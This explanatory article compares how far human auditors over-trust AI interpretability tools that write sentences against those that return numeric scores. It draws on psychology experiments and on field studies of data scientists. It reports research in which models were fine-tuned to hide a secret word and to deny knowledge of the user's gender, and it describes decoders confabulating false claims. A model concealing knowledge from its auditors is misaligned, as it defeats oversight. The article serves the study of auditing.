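# Human over-trust of natural-language explanations of AI models compared with numeric interpretability scores

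## What auditors read, and what over-trust means

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model, rather than what it outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, breaks text into small pieces called tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Activations hold information that shapes the model's output but may never appear in it. Auditors, who inspect models for hidden knowledge, goals or faults, want to read that information.

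Nobody can make sense of the thousands of raw numbers in an activation, so auditors use tools that summarize them. Some tools return a single number, while others use a second language model to write sentences about the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic read such sentences while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

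A sentence about a model's internal state is easy to understand, but it can be specific, confidently worded and wrong. Auditors may over-trust such sentences, believing them more often or more firmly than their accuracy warrants. Numbers can also mislead, and whether sentences mislead people more depends on the readers as much as on the tools. No published experiment appears to have shown human auditors the same finding in each form the tools produce, so the evidence comes from related research. Judging that evidence requires knowing what the tools return, how they produce it, and exactly what counts as over-trust.

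### One secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set up a guessing game in which the auditor tries to find a model's secret word, so the audit question has an exact answer. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, giving each copy its own word. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a narrow set of examples, in this case short conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word and a user fails to guess it. The word never occurs in the conversations, so a copy can learn it only from the hints. The copy with the word "moon" describes itself as a solitary traveler in the night sky, and its training discourages it from confirming even a correct guess.

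Suppose the word is "blue". For a property such as "this activation involves blue", a probe returns one number between 0 and 1, such as 0.88 (an invented figure).

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of active features, each with a strength. When Cywiński and colleagues ran one on the copy whose word was "smile", feature 9936 (of about 16,000) was strongly active on several tokens of a response that never contained the word. Auditors can't interpret a bare feature number, so they usually see it with a feature label, a short description of what the feature responds to.

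A free-text decoder answers in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) opens with a model playing a game in which its secret word is "tree". The paper's decoder produced both the aim of the game and the word from the model's activations.

Real lists of labels are vaguer than a decoder's answer. In a follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave such lists to an automated auditor, a small language model. One of the secrets in that study was the user's gender, which the inspected model had learned but would deny knowing. For an exchange about posture at a desk, the list for the "female" model began with "references to women and their personal narratives or experiences". It also included a label about knee-ligament injuries a few lines down and several about pronouns further on. The published list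 leaves out features unrelated to gender, so the full one was even noisier. An auditor has to draw a conclusion from such a list, whereas a decoder's sentence states one.

### Tools that return numbers

A probe is a small classifier for one property that a researcher picks in advance. To build one for "blue", the researcher collects activations from texts that involve the word and from texts that do not, and fits one weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies every number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

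$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $s$ the probe score. In an invented example with an activation of only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), weights (0.5, 1, 0.7) and constant −0.1, the total is 1 − 1 + 2.1 − 0.1 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until texts with the property score near 1 and the others near 0. A score of 0.88 looks like an 88% chance of being right, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

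Probes are simple, but Anthropic points out in its account of activation oracles that every new property needs a new probe, and that a probe can detect only the property in its training data. An auditor therefore needs twenty probes to check for twenty suspected words, and can't train any without first suspecting something specific.

Sparse autoencoders need no suspect. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, the features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Its encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature and sets most of these strengths to zero. Its decoder then adds the feature directions $d_i$ together in those proportions:

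$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training reduces the squared distance between the original $h$ and the rebuilt $\hat{h}$ while keeping the number of active features small. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to correspond to a recognisable theme. The strength $f_i$ is called the feature activation.

A feature's label comes after this arithmetic, typically from a language model that reads the passages where the feature is most active and briefly describes what they share. An auditor therefore reads both a number and a description, and either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, the feature may be active but badly described. Someone also has to decide which features to show. In the follow-up paper, Cywiński and colleagues multiplied a feature's mean activation by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is how often the feature is active across a large body of text,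 so that features active almost everywhere ranked lower. Their automated auditor did better with lists of related tokens than with labels, which were broader and uneven in quality. That result concerns a small language model, and human readers may differ.

The earlier guessing-game study didn't use labels. Cywiński and colleagues instead matched each of the 20 words to its feature by hand ("dance" had two plausible candidates) and checked whether the right feature was the strongest. It was in 12% of attempts, and it was among the five strongest in 35%. So a feature list can leave an auditor without the answer even when the labels are perfect.

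### Tools that return sentences

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as input alongside ordinary text and answers questions about them. To use one, an auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and saves its activations from one layer. The oracle's own prompt states the layer number, contains one placeholder token for each saved activation, and ends with a question such as "What is the secret word?". While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

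$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the saved activation and discards its length. The factor $\lVert h_i \rVert$ rescales it to match the oracle's own activation at that position. Karvonen and colleagues add the result to the oracle's activation instead of overwriting it, because overwriting made the activations grow out of bounds during training. The oracle then generates its answer token by token, like any chatbot.

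The oracle learned to answer questions from about a million training examples. Some are questions about a chatbot's instructions, which the oracle must answer using only the chatbot's activations. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the place where the activation came from. None of the examples involve a model with a secret, so any answer about a secret word requires the oracle to generalize beyond its training data. The examples also don't teach the oracle to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

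*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives an example of two answers from an oracle about a model that was hiding the word "blue". One answer was right and the other was wrong. When prompted for a confidence from 0 to 100, the oracle output 100 both times.

A subtler problem is that an oracle may make inferences that the inspected model has not made. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several traits of a user but has not combined them into the prediction that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine them itself and output "Irish". The auditor would then wrongly attribute that prediction to the inspected model, and could not detect the mistake from the output alone.

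A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, takes no question. It pairs two language models, both of which start as copies of the inspected one. The verbalizer turns an activation into a passage of text. The reconstructor receives only that passage and has to produce the activation again. If $z$ is the passage and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

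over a large body of text. The reasoning is that a passage from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of what the activation contains.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained verbalizer output nonsense, so they first trained it to imitate another model's summaries of the source texts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer generates passages and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to map the current passages back to activations. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures reconstruction quality. It is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Training on the summaries alone brings an NLA's FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

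FVE is an average over whole activations, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that a claim in the passage has a 70% chance of being true. A passage is rewarded for how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, regardless of whether its individual claims are true.

An auditor using an NLA reads several short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens in total, for a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print one such passage for a prompt made up of the words "A rhyming couplet" and a line about grabbing a carrot. The passage points to an upcoming rhyme on "rabbit", and the model did end its next line with "rabbit". The passage also mentions a "Foolish poetry!" header, in the same tone as the accurate remark about the rabbit, but the prompt has no header. A specific false claim like this is a confabulation.

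Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that probes and sparse autoencoders have less capacity to invent things, since they only perform simple linear operations on the activation. If they are right, numeric scores and natural-language explanations already differ in accuracy before anyone reads them, which makes it harder to tell how much readers contribute to over-trust.

### Measuring the reader

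Studies of trust measure two different things, reported trust and behaviour. Reported trust is how far people say they trust a tool when a questionnaire asks, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. Behaviour is what they do with the tool's output, such as accepting it, checking it against another tool, flagging the model because of it or releasing the model in spite of it. The two can differ. An auditor may report little trust in a decoder and still spend a week on a hypothesis it produced, or may rate it highly while checking every line. Over-trust harms an audit through what auditors do, so a questionnaire alone is weak evidence of it.

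Two rates describe readers' behaviour. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a reader accepts, and under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that a reader rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who accepts everything has an over-reliance of 100% and an under-reliance of zero, while someone who rejects everything has the reverse. If a new display lowers over-reliance only because people reject more of everything, it has not helped them find the errors.

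Stated confidence needs other measures, such as calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Torrielli and colleagues apply this to the tool, so answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Reader calibration applies the same definition to the reader's confidence. The two are independent, because a reader who has learned to discount a badly calibrated tool can still be well calibrated about it.

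The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width, in the work of Torrielli and colleagues), takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \bigr|$$

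An ECE of zero is perfect, but Torrielli and colleagues point out that confidence can be useless even when ECE is low. Anyone who gives every answer the same confidence, close to the overall accuracy, will score well without helping to pick out the correct answers. The AUROC reveals this problem. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no signal, so constant confidence scores 0.5.

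### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A decoder gives 100 answers, 41 correct and 59 wrong. Its readers report 80% confidence on average. They accept 37 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones.

The readers' overconfidence is their mean confidence minus the answers' accuracy, 80 − 41 = 39 percentage points. They accept 40 of the 59 wrong answers, an over-reliance of 68%, and reject 4 of the 41 correct answers, an under-reliance of 10%. They can partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since they accept 90% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. If every reader stated exactly 80% confidence for every answer, all 100 answers would fall into one bin, the ECE would be 0.39 and the AUROC would be 0.5.

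Now the same readers receive 100 outputs from a probe, 75 of which are right. They again state 80% on average, and they accept 17 of the 25 wrong outputs.

| | Decoder (sentences) | Probe (scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 100 | 41 | 75 |
| Readers' mean confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 39 points | 5 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 of 59 | 17 of 25 |
| Over-reliance | 68% | 68% |

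The sentences look nearly eight times as bad as the scores when judged by overconfidence. But readers stated the same confidence in both tools and were equally ready to accept an error, so the whole 34-point difference comes from the tools' accuracy. A study that reported only overconfidence would wrongly attribute that difference to the use of prose rather than to the decoder's errors.

Over-reliance is less prone to this confusion because it is measured only on wrong outputs, but the tool's accuracy can still affect it. A good tool's few errors may be harder to spot than a poor tool's many errors, and people who often see mistakes may become more careful.

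A study can isolate the effect of presentation only if it holds accuracy fixed. Suppose auditors are randomly split into two groups that see the same 100 answers from the decoder, 41 of them correct. One group reads the answers as confident sentences, and the other reads them as bare words with a score. If the first group states 80% confidence in the answers and the second states 55%, the 25-point difference comes from the presentation, apart from chance.

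Equal accuracy is hard to achieve with real tools, because the format of an answer affects how often it is right. One of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested found the secret word in 41% of cases when it answered in free text and in 65% when it had to score a fixed list of 20 candidates. The accuracy expected from chance also varies. A random guess is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question for a probe, but only one time in twenty on the list of words. To isolate the effect of format, an experimenter therefore has to fix the answers first, including the errors, and then show each one to some readers as a score and to others as a sentence.

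## Why prose may persuade more than a number, and why a number may persuade too

Long before free-text decoders existed, psychologists ran experiments that kept a claim fixed and varied its presentation. The claims were about things like the locations of cities, not the contents of an activation, but the results suggest several ways in which prose can make people believe a claim more than they should. A smaller body of work suggests that numbers can do this too.

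### Ease of reading

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at chance level and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often.

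The colour of a sentence has nothing to do with where Osorno is, so the ease of reading, which psychologists call fluency, must have shifted the judgments. People who don't know the answer have little else to go on, so they may judge a statement true because it feels easy to read. Auditors are often in that position, because they can't look up what an activation contains.

The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect on how true people judge it to be, typically about 0.49. That could matter to an auditor who reads decoder passages for many neighbouring tokens and sees the same false claim in several.

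People can also learn to distrust fluency. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate it with falsehood, and found the usual link between fluency and truth harder to reverse when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour. But this kind of learning requires feedback about which statements were false. People can get that feedback in a guessing game with a known secret word, but usually not when auditing a new model.

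Fluency gives a decoder's answer an advantage over a long list of feature labels, which is harder to read. It doesn't clearly give prose an advantage over a probe score, since "0.88" is as easy to read as any sentence.

### The feeling of understanding

A reader can believe a true sentence and still overestimate how much it explains. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied a related error, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. The 2024 paper *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They next wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding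 again.

Participants rated their understanding of the items higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since reported this overestimation in experts as well as novices.

Auditors may be prone to the same error because they are trying to understand a mechanism. Someone who reads that a model is preparing a rhyme on "rabbit" may feel they know how the model writes verse, although the sentence describes none of the steps. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts, without measuring the effect, that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow answer from an authoritative source for a deep one.

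The original procedure suggests a remedy in which auditors must write out how a finding would produce the model's behaviour. However, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies (the researchers filed their plans in advance) in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Explaining may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them which belief is weak. For an auditor, that could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

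### Irrelevant detail

A decoder's passage can surround a weak claim with technical detail. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested how such detail affects readers by asking people how satisfying they found explanations of psychological phenomena.

One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation only restated the finding that people make more mistakes about others' knowledge than about their own. Some participants saw versions that also mentioned brain scans and frontal-lobe circuitry, details that added nothing to the logic.

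*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the original study, which tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to experts.

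The added sentence also made the explanations longer, and longer explanations may look more thorough. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two factors in a study of 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each raised satisfaction on its own. When people compared a good and a bad explanation directly, they usually chose the good one, except, according to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

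The effect of length matters for NLAs because their passages run to several paragraphs. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, a 2018 paper, cites evidence that people also prefer explanations with more causes and explanations that attach an empty label to a phenomenon. Feature labels might appeal for the same reason as empty labels, because they name a pattern without explaining what the model does with it.

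The replications had less clear results than the original study. Väth and colleagues used the curse-of-knowledge item in a university lecture for biology and biochemistry students. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 students each rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Mean rating | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

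Here the neuroscience lowered ratings of the good explanation and hardly changed those of the bad one. Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online study in which 430 people rated explanations of 18 phenomena. Neuroscience raised ratings among less expert participants, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Unlike in the original experiments, it didn't help bad explanations significantly more than good ones. Some experienced academics still gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the result, so expertise wasn't a reliable defence.

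Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect on people's satisfaction was stronger than the effect on how convincing they found the material or on their verdicts as mock jurors. So irrelevant detail may raise an auditor's reported trust more than it changes what the auditor does.

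Evidence is weaker for the similar claim that brain images make nearby text more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on an earlier finding of this effect. When their attempts failed, they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Their results show that adding technical decoration to a text doesn't automatically make it more persuasive.

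### The authority of numbers

Numbers also appeal to people because they seem more precise and objective than words. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared numbers and words by showing participants videos of three simulated robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots all took the same actions, and only the text beside them differed.

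The first robot gave reasons, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. The second only stated its action, for example "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, such as 1.32998974. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, and it always took the action with the highest value.

The robot used the numbers in deciding what to do. A separate language system, which played no part in those decisions, produced plausible reasons for them, as if a human had taken the same action and was thinking aloud.

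The participants were 96 undergraduates taking an AI course and 83 crowd workers with no background in AI. After watching each robot both succeed and fail, they ranked the three on several qualities, including how confident they were that each could do its task. In this table, "tied" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

| | AI students | No AI background |
|---|---|---|
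| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first; statements and numbers tied | Reasons and statements tied; numbers last |
| Perceived intelligence | Reasons first, then numbers, then statements | All three tied |

Both groups had more confidence in the robot that gave reasons than in the one that displayed numbers, even though only the numbers came from the decision process. This is the most direct evidence here that prose can persuade more than numbers, but it probably overstates prose's advantage over a probe score, because a probe score is labeled with the property it measures.

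The rankings for intelligence were different. The AI students rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent, even though they found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements. Some wrote that mathematics had an "aura of intelligence". Others expected to use the numbers to debug the robot, including some who admitted that they didn't understand them. The numbers were Q-values, which can show which action the robot rates highest but not why. Some of the crowd workers took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign of a higher intelligence.

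Across all the qualities, the AI students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice the crowd workers'. Some technical training may make numbers more appealing, and field studies have found that even working data scientists over-trust explanatory charts. Ehsan and colleagues only asked people to rank the robots, so their study measures what impresses people but cannot show how many wrong explanations they would accept.

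### Words for probability

Tools can also report their uncertainty in words or numbers. The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten found that people attach widely varying numbers to words such as "likely". If a tool reports that a model is "likely" to be hiding the word "blue", one auditor might take that to mean a 60% chance and another 85%, and they might never notice that they disagree. If the tool instead reported 70%, both would have the same number in mind. That number could still be badly calibrated, and it might look more like a measurement than "likely" does.

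This research concerns words that express uncertainty, but decoder text often contains none, so the auditor must decide how much to doubt it without any cue from the wording. Finding out whether adding hedges to AI output would help requires experiments on AI output itself.

### What the mechanisms predict for auditors

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and they judged short statements or explanations in a single sitting. None used an interpretability tool. Auditors can spend days on a model, compare several tools and look for evidence against a finding. The experiments therefore can't show how large any of these effects would be in an audit, or whether they would persist after the auditor's checks. They do suggest where to look for the effects, because different predictions follow from each mechanism.

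If fluency makes explanations more persuasive, auditors should accept a false claim more often when it is clearly written than when it is clumsily written. They should also believe a decoder's sentence more readily than a noisy list of labels that points to the same conclusion, but not necessarily more readily than a single score. The effect of fluency should be largest when auditors have no other evidence.

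The experiments on irrelevant detail suggest that an NLA passage of several paragraphs should inspire more confidence than an oracle's one-word answer because it is longer, even if both contain the same error. The illusion of explanatory depth concerns auditors' own understanding, so researchers could test for it by asking auditors to predict what the model will do next. If auditors are under the illusion, reading a passage should raise their confidence in their predictions more than it improves the predictions.

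Scores are probably most persuasive when they look like measurements. An auditor might trust 0.8813 more than 0.9, although the extra digits are not evidence that the probe is right. A number and a label together may be riskier than either alone, because a precise activation value may make a wrong label beside it look more reliable.

What we should expect from expertise depends on what the expert can check. Neuroscience experts could see that the sentence about the frontal lobe explained nothing, whereas the AI students mostly had a sense that they could work with numbers. An auditor who knows how probes are trained can ask which texts a probe learned from and whether they resemble the current case. Knowing how a decoder was trained gives an auditor reason for general caution, but it doesn't show which sentence in a passage is false. Expertise should therefore protect auditors better against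 a misleading score than against a confabulation, unless they can test the claim another way.

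## Field studies and surveys of people who use explanation tools

Compared with students judging sentences about cities, data scientists are more like auditors. They build models for a living, and many use software that explains a model's predictions. The claim that even these experts over-trust explanations comes largely from Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They watched 11 data scientists use such software and then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. The software showed charts and numbers, with no written explanations.

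### Additive models and SHAP

The participants used one of two tools, each of which explained a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models made these predictions from a table of 1994 US census data, with inputs such as age and education.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, computes a separate score for each input, adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability:

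$$p = \sigma\bigl(b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots\bigr)$$

Here $x_1$ might be a person's age, $f_1$ the curve the model has learned for age, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function that probes also use. Unlike a probe's fixed weights, a GAM's curves can bend, so the total might rise with age until 50 and then fall. Each curve depends on only one input, so software can plot it, and together the plots describe the whole model.

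SHAP explains the predictions of models that are too complex to plot in this way. It divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a formula from game theory. Suppose a model gives the average person a 25% chance of a high income but gives one 45-year-old graduate 65% (these numbers are invented). SHAP has to divide the extra 40 points between age and education. If the model learns her age first, its estimate rises from 25% to 35%, so age earns 10 points. If it learns about her degree first, the estimate rises to 45%, and age then adds the last 20 points. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives age 15 points and education 25. For $n$ inputs, the score of input $i$ is

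$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[\, v(B_{i,\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_{i,\pi}) \,\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ runs over every possible order of the inputs, $B_{i,\pi}$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the model's estimate when it knows only the inputs in the brackets.

Both tools ranked the inputs by overall importance, plotted the effect of each and broke down individual predictions. The models were about equally accurate, at 90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the model that SHAP explained.

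### Faults in plain view

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often faced at work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise for 11 others. Each participant explored the data and one of the tools, chosen at random, and answered ten questions.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
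| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into bins such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
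| Too few examples | A request for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The scoring was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing the problem. Even so, participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average. They did best on the last two, where the question contained a hint. Together, they noticed the four faults in the data in 11 out of 44 chances.

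Their confidence was still high. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0.

The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the age chart. One participant remarked on it and moved on: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, saw that the result agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence ratings. But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so the results were bound to agree. An auditor could make a similar mistake by checking one decoder against another with the same training.

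Not everyone relied on the tools too much. Two participants made little use of them, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

The charts in this exercise were accurate, because the model had learned to treat 38 as a special age. The participants mistakenly trusted the data and the model even though the charts gave them reason for doubt. Auditors who believe a confabulation make a different mistake, because the tool's output is false.

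### When the charts were false

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people, randomly assigning each to one of the explanation tools and to either normal or manipulated charts. In the manipulated charts, they rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important, and vice versa.

Respondents who saw the manipulated charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they were using the GAM. But they rated the explanations about as reasonable as other respondents did, rated the model about as ready for deployment, and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all groups, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. With only about 50 people in each group, the survey could have missed small differences, and rating an imaginary deployment is easier than approving a real one.

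Some respondents made up reasons to fit the charts. One person who was shown manipulated SHAP charts reasoned that having a college education and a full-time job, being married and being white pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

Many respondents didn't know what the charts measured. Kaur and colleagues asked them to describe the axis that showed the score, then graded their answers.

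| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | Single input | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

People who gave wrong answers often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the correct answer. Auditors could similarly mistake a feature's activation strength for the probability that its label is right.

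Few respondents could explain the scores, but their confidence still partly reflected how well they read the charts. Those who felt they understood the charts better also answered more factual questions about them correctly, with a correlation of 0.49.

### Testing a more interactive design

Kaur, Nori and colleagues suspected that the charts encouraged quick judgments, and they suggested more interactive tools that would make people think harder. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues tested that idea in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners.

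They theorized that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Economists call this satisficing, and the broader idea that people reason within such limits is called bounded rationality. If a chart quickly suggests a plausible answer, people may stop there, but interactive features might keep them looking.

The researchers used the same census data and randomly assigned participants to five groups. Two groups saw static charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Two others used interactive tools, one Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and the other Google's What-If Tool, which let them compare people in the data and change inputs to see how the prediction changed. The control group had an ordinary programming notebook with no ready-made explanations. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, with optional hints.

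| Average | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

The control group got significantly more answers right than any group with an explanation tool, by 15 to 18 percentage points. People found the interactive tools harder to use than the static charts, and several complained about the number of controls. They spent about as little time on the questions with the interactive tools as with the static charts, and did no better.

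The groups with tools averaged 41% to 44%, close to what they would have scored by guessing. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%.

That makes satisficing a less certain explanation. Three of the five options were plausible, so someone guessing at random would have chosen a plausible one 60% of the time, and the groups with tools did so 55% to 65% of the time. Those rates fit hurried guessing nearly as well as satisficing. However, Kaur and colleagues report that people's plausible but wrong answers were mostly the ones the charts made look obvious, which supports satisficing.

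The control group also had some access to explanations. Its hints pointed to code for generating some of them, and one question's hint showed the same kind of chart that the other groups saw automatically. Its members read more documentation and wrote more code. The experiment therefore mainly compared ready-made explanations with ones people had to work for, so the result doesn't mean that auditors would do better without explanations.

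Participants who were more confident in their answers tended to get fewer right, with a correlation of −0.25. This may partly reflect the difference between groups, because the control group was both less confident and more accurate. The earlier survey found a positive correlation for reading the charts, whereas these questions also required drawing conclusions about the data and the model. People may be able to tell whether they can read a chart but not whether they have drawn the right conclusion from it.

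### Explanations in ordinary work

People may behave differently when they know a model well and have to deal with the consequences of deploying it. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers.

Many participants had tried SHAP or LIME, and they were often uneasy about both. LIME explains a prediction by changing the inputs slightly and observing how the output changes. One data scientist in finance found that it gave very different results from one run to the next. He said SHAP was more consistent, but he still regarded its scores as estimates. People who have used a tool repeatedly may notice flaws they would miss in a one-hour exercise.

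In the interviews, some doctors also used explanations as further evidence for a decision when the model agreed with them. People who build models use explanations to win the trust of managers, clients and compliance staff, who often know less about the tools. The person who knows a tool's weaknesses is therefore often not the person who acts on its output, a problem that experiments with one reader at a time can't show. An auditor who doubts a decoder may still quote it in a report, and the caveats may be dropped before the quote reaches whoever decides whether to release the model.

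Hong and colleagues recruited participants through their professional contacts and asked those participants to suggest others, so the sample was probably unusually interested in explanations. The interviews show in detail how people reason about tools, but we cannot use them to estimate how often people accept a wrong explanation.

### Later evidence on experts

A small follow-up at the bank ING is some evidence against the claim that experts over-trust their tools. For the master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) took the exercise that 11 data scientists had done, adapted it to credit data, and ran it with ten people. Nine of them noticed the spike that false values had created, compared with four of the original 11. They rated the model's readiness to deploy at an average of 2.85 out of 7.

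They were no better at finding the subtler faults. Across duplicate categories, redundant inputs and arbitrary categories, they noticed four of a possible 30, compared with seven of 33 in the original exercise. Baghele found little over-reliance. More often, people noticed something odd and didn't investigate, which he classed as under-using the tool. The two samples are too small to show whether bankers are more careful, though that would make sense, since Hong and colleagues found that data scientists in regulated industries often have to justify their models to compliance staff.

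More recent interviews also suggest that specialists doubt their tools. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), only four of 15 experts reported that their explanation methods met their goals. The experts still mentioned SHAP and LIME most often, and some compared their results with those of other methods. But the interviews measured reported trust rather than behaviour.

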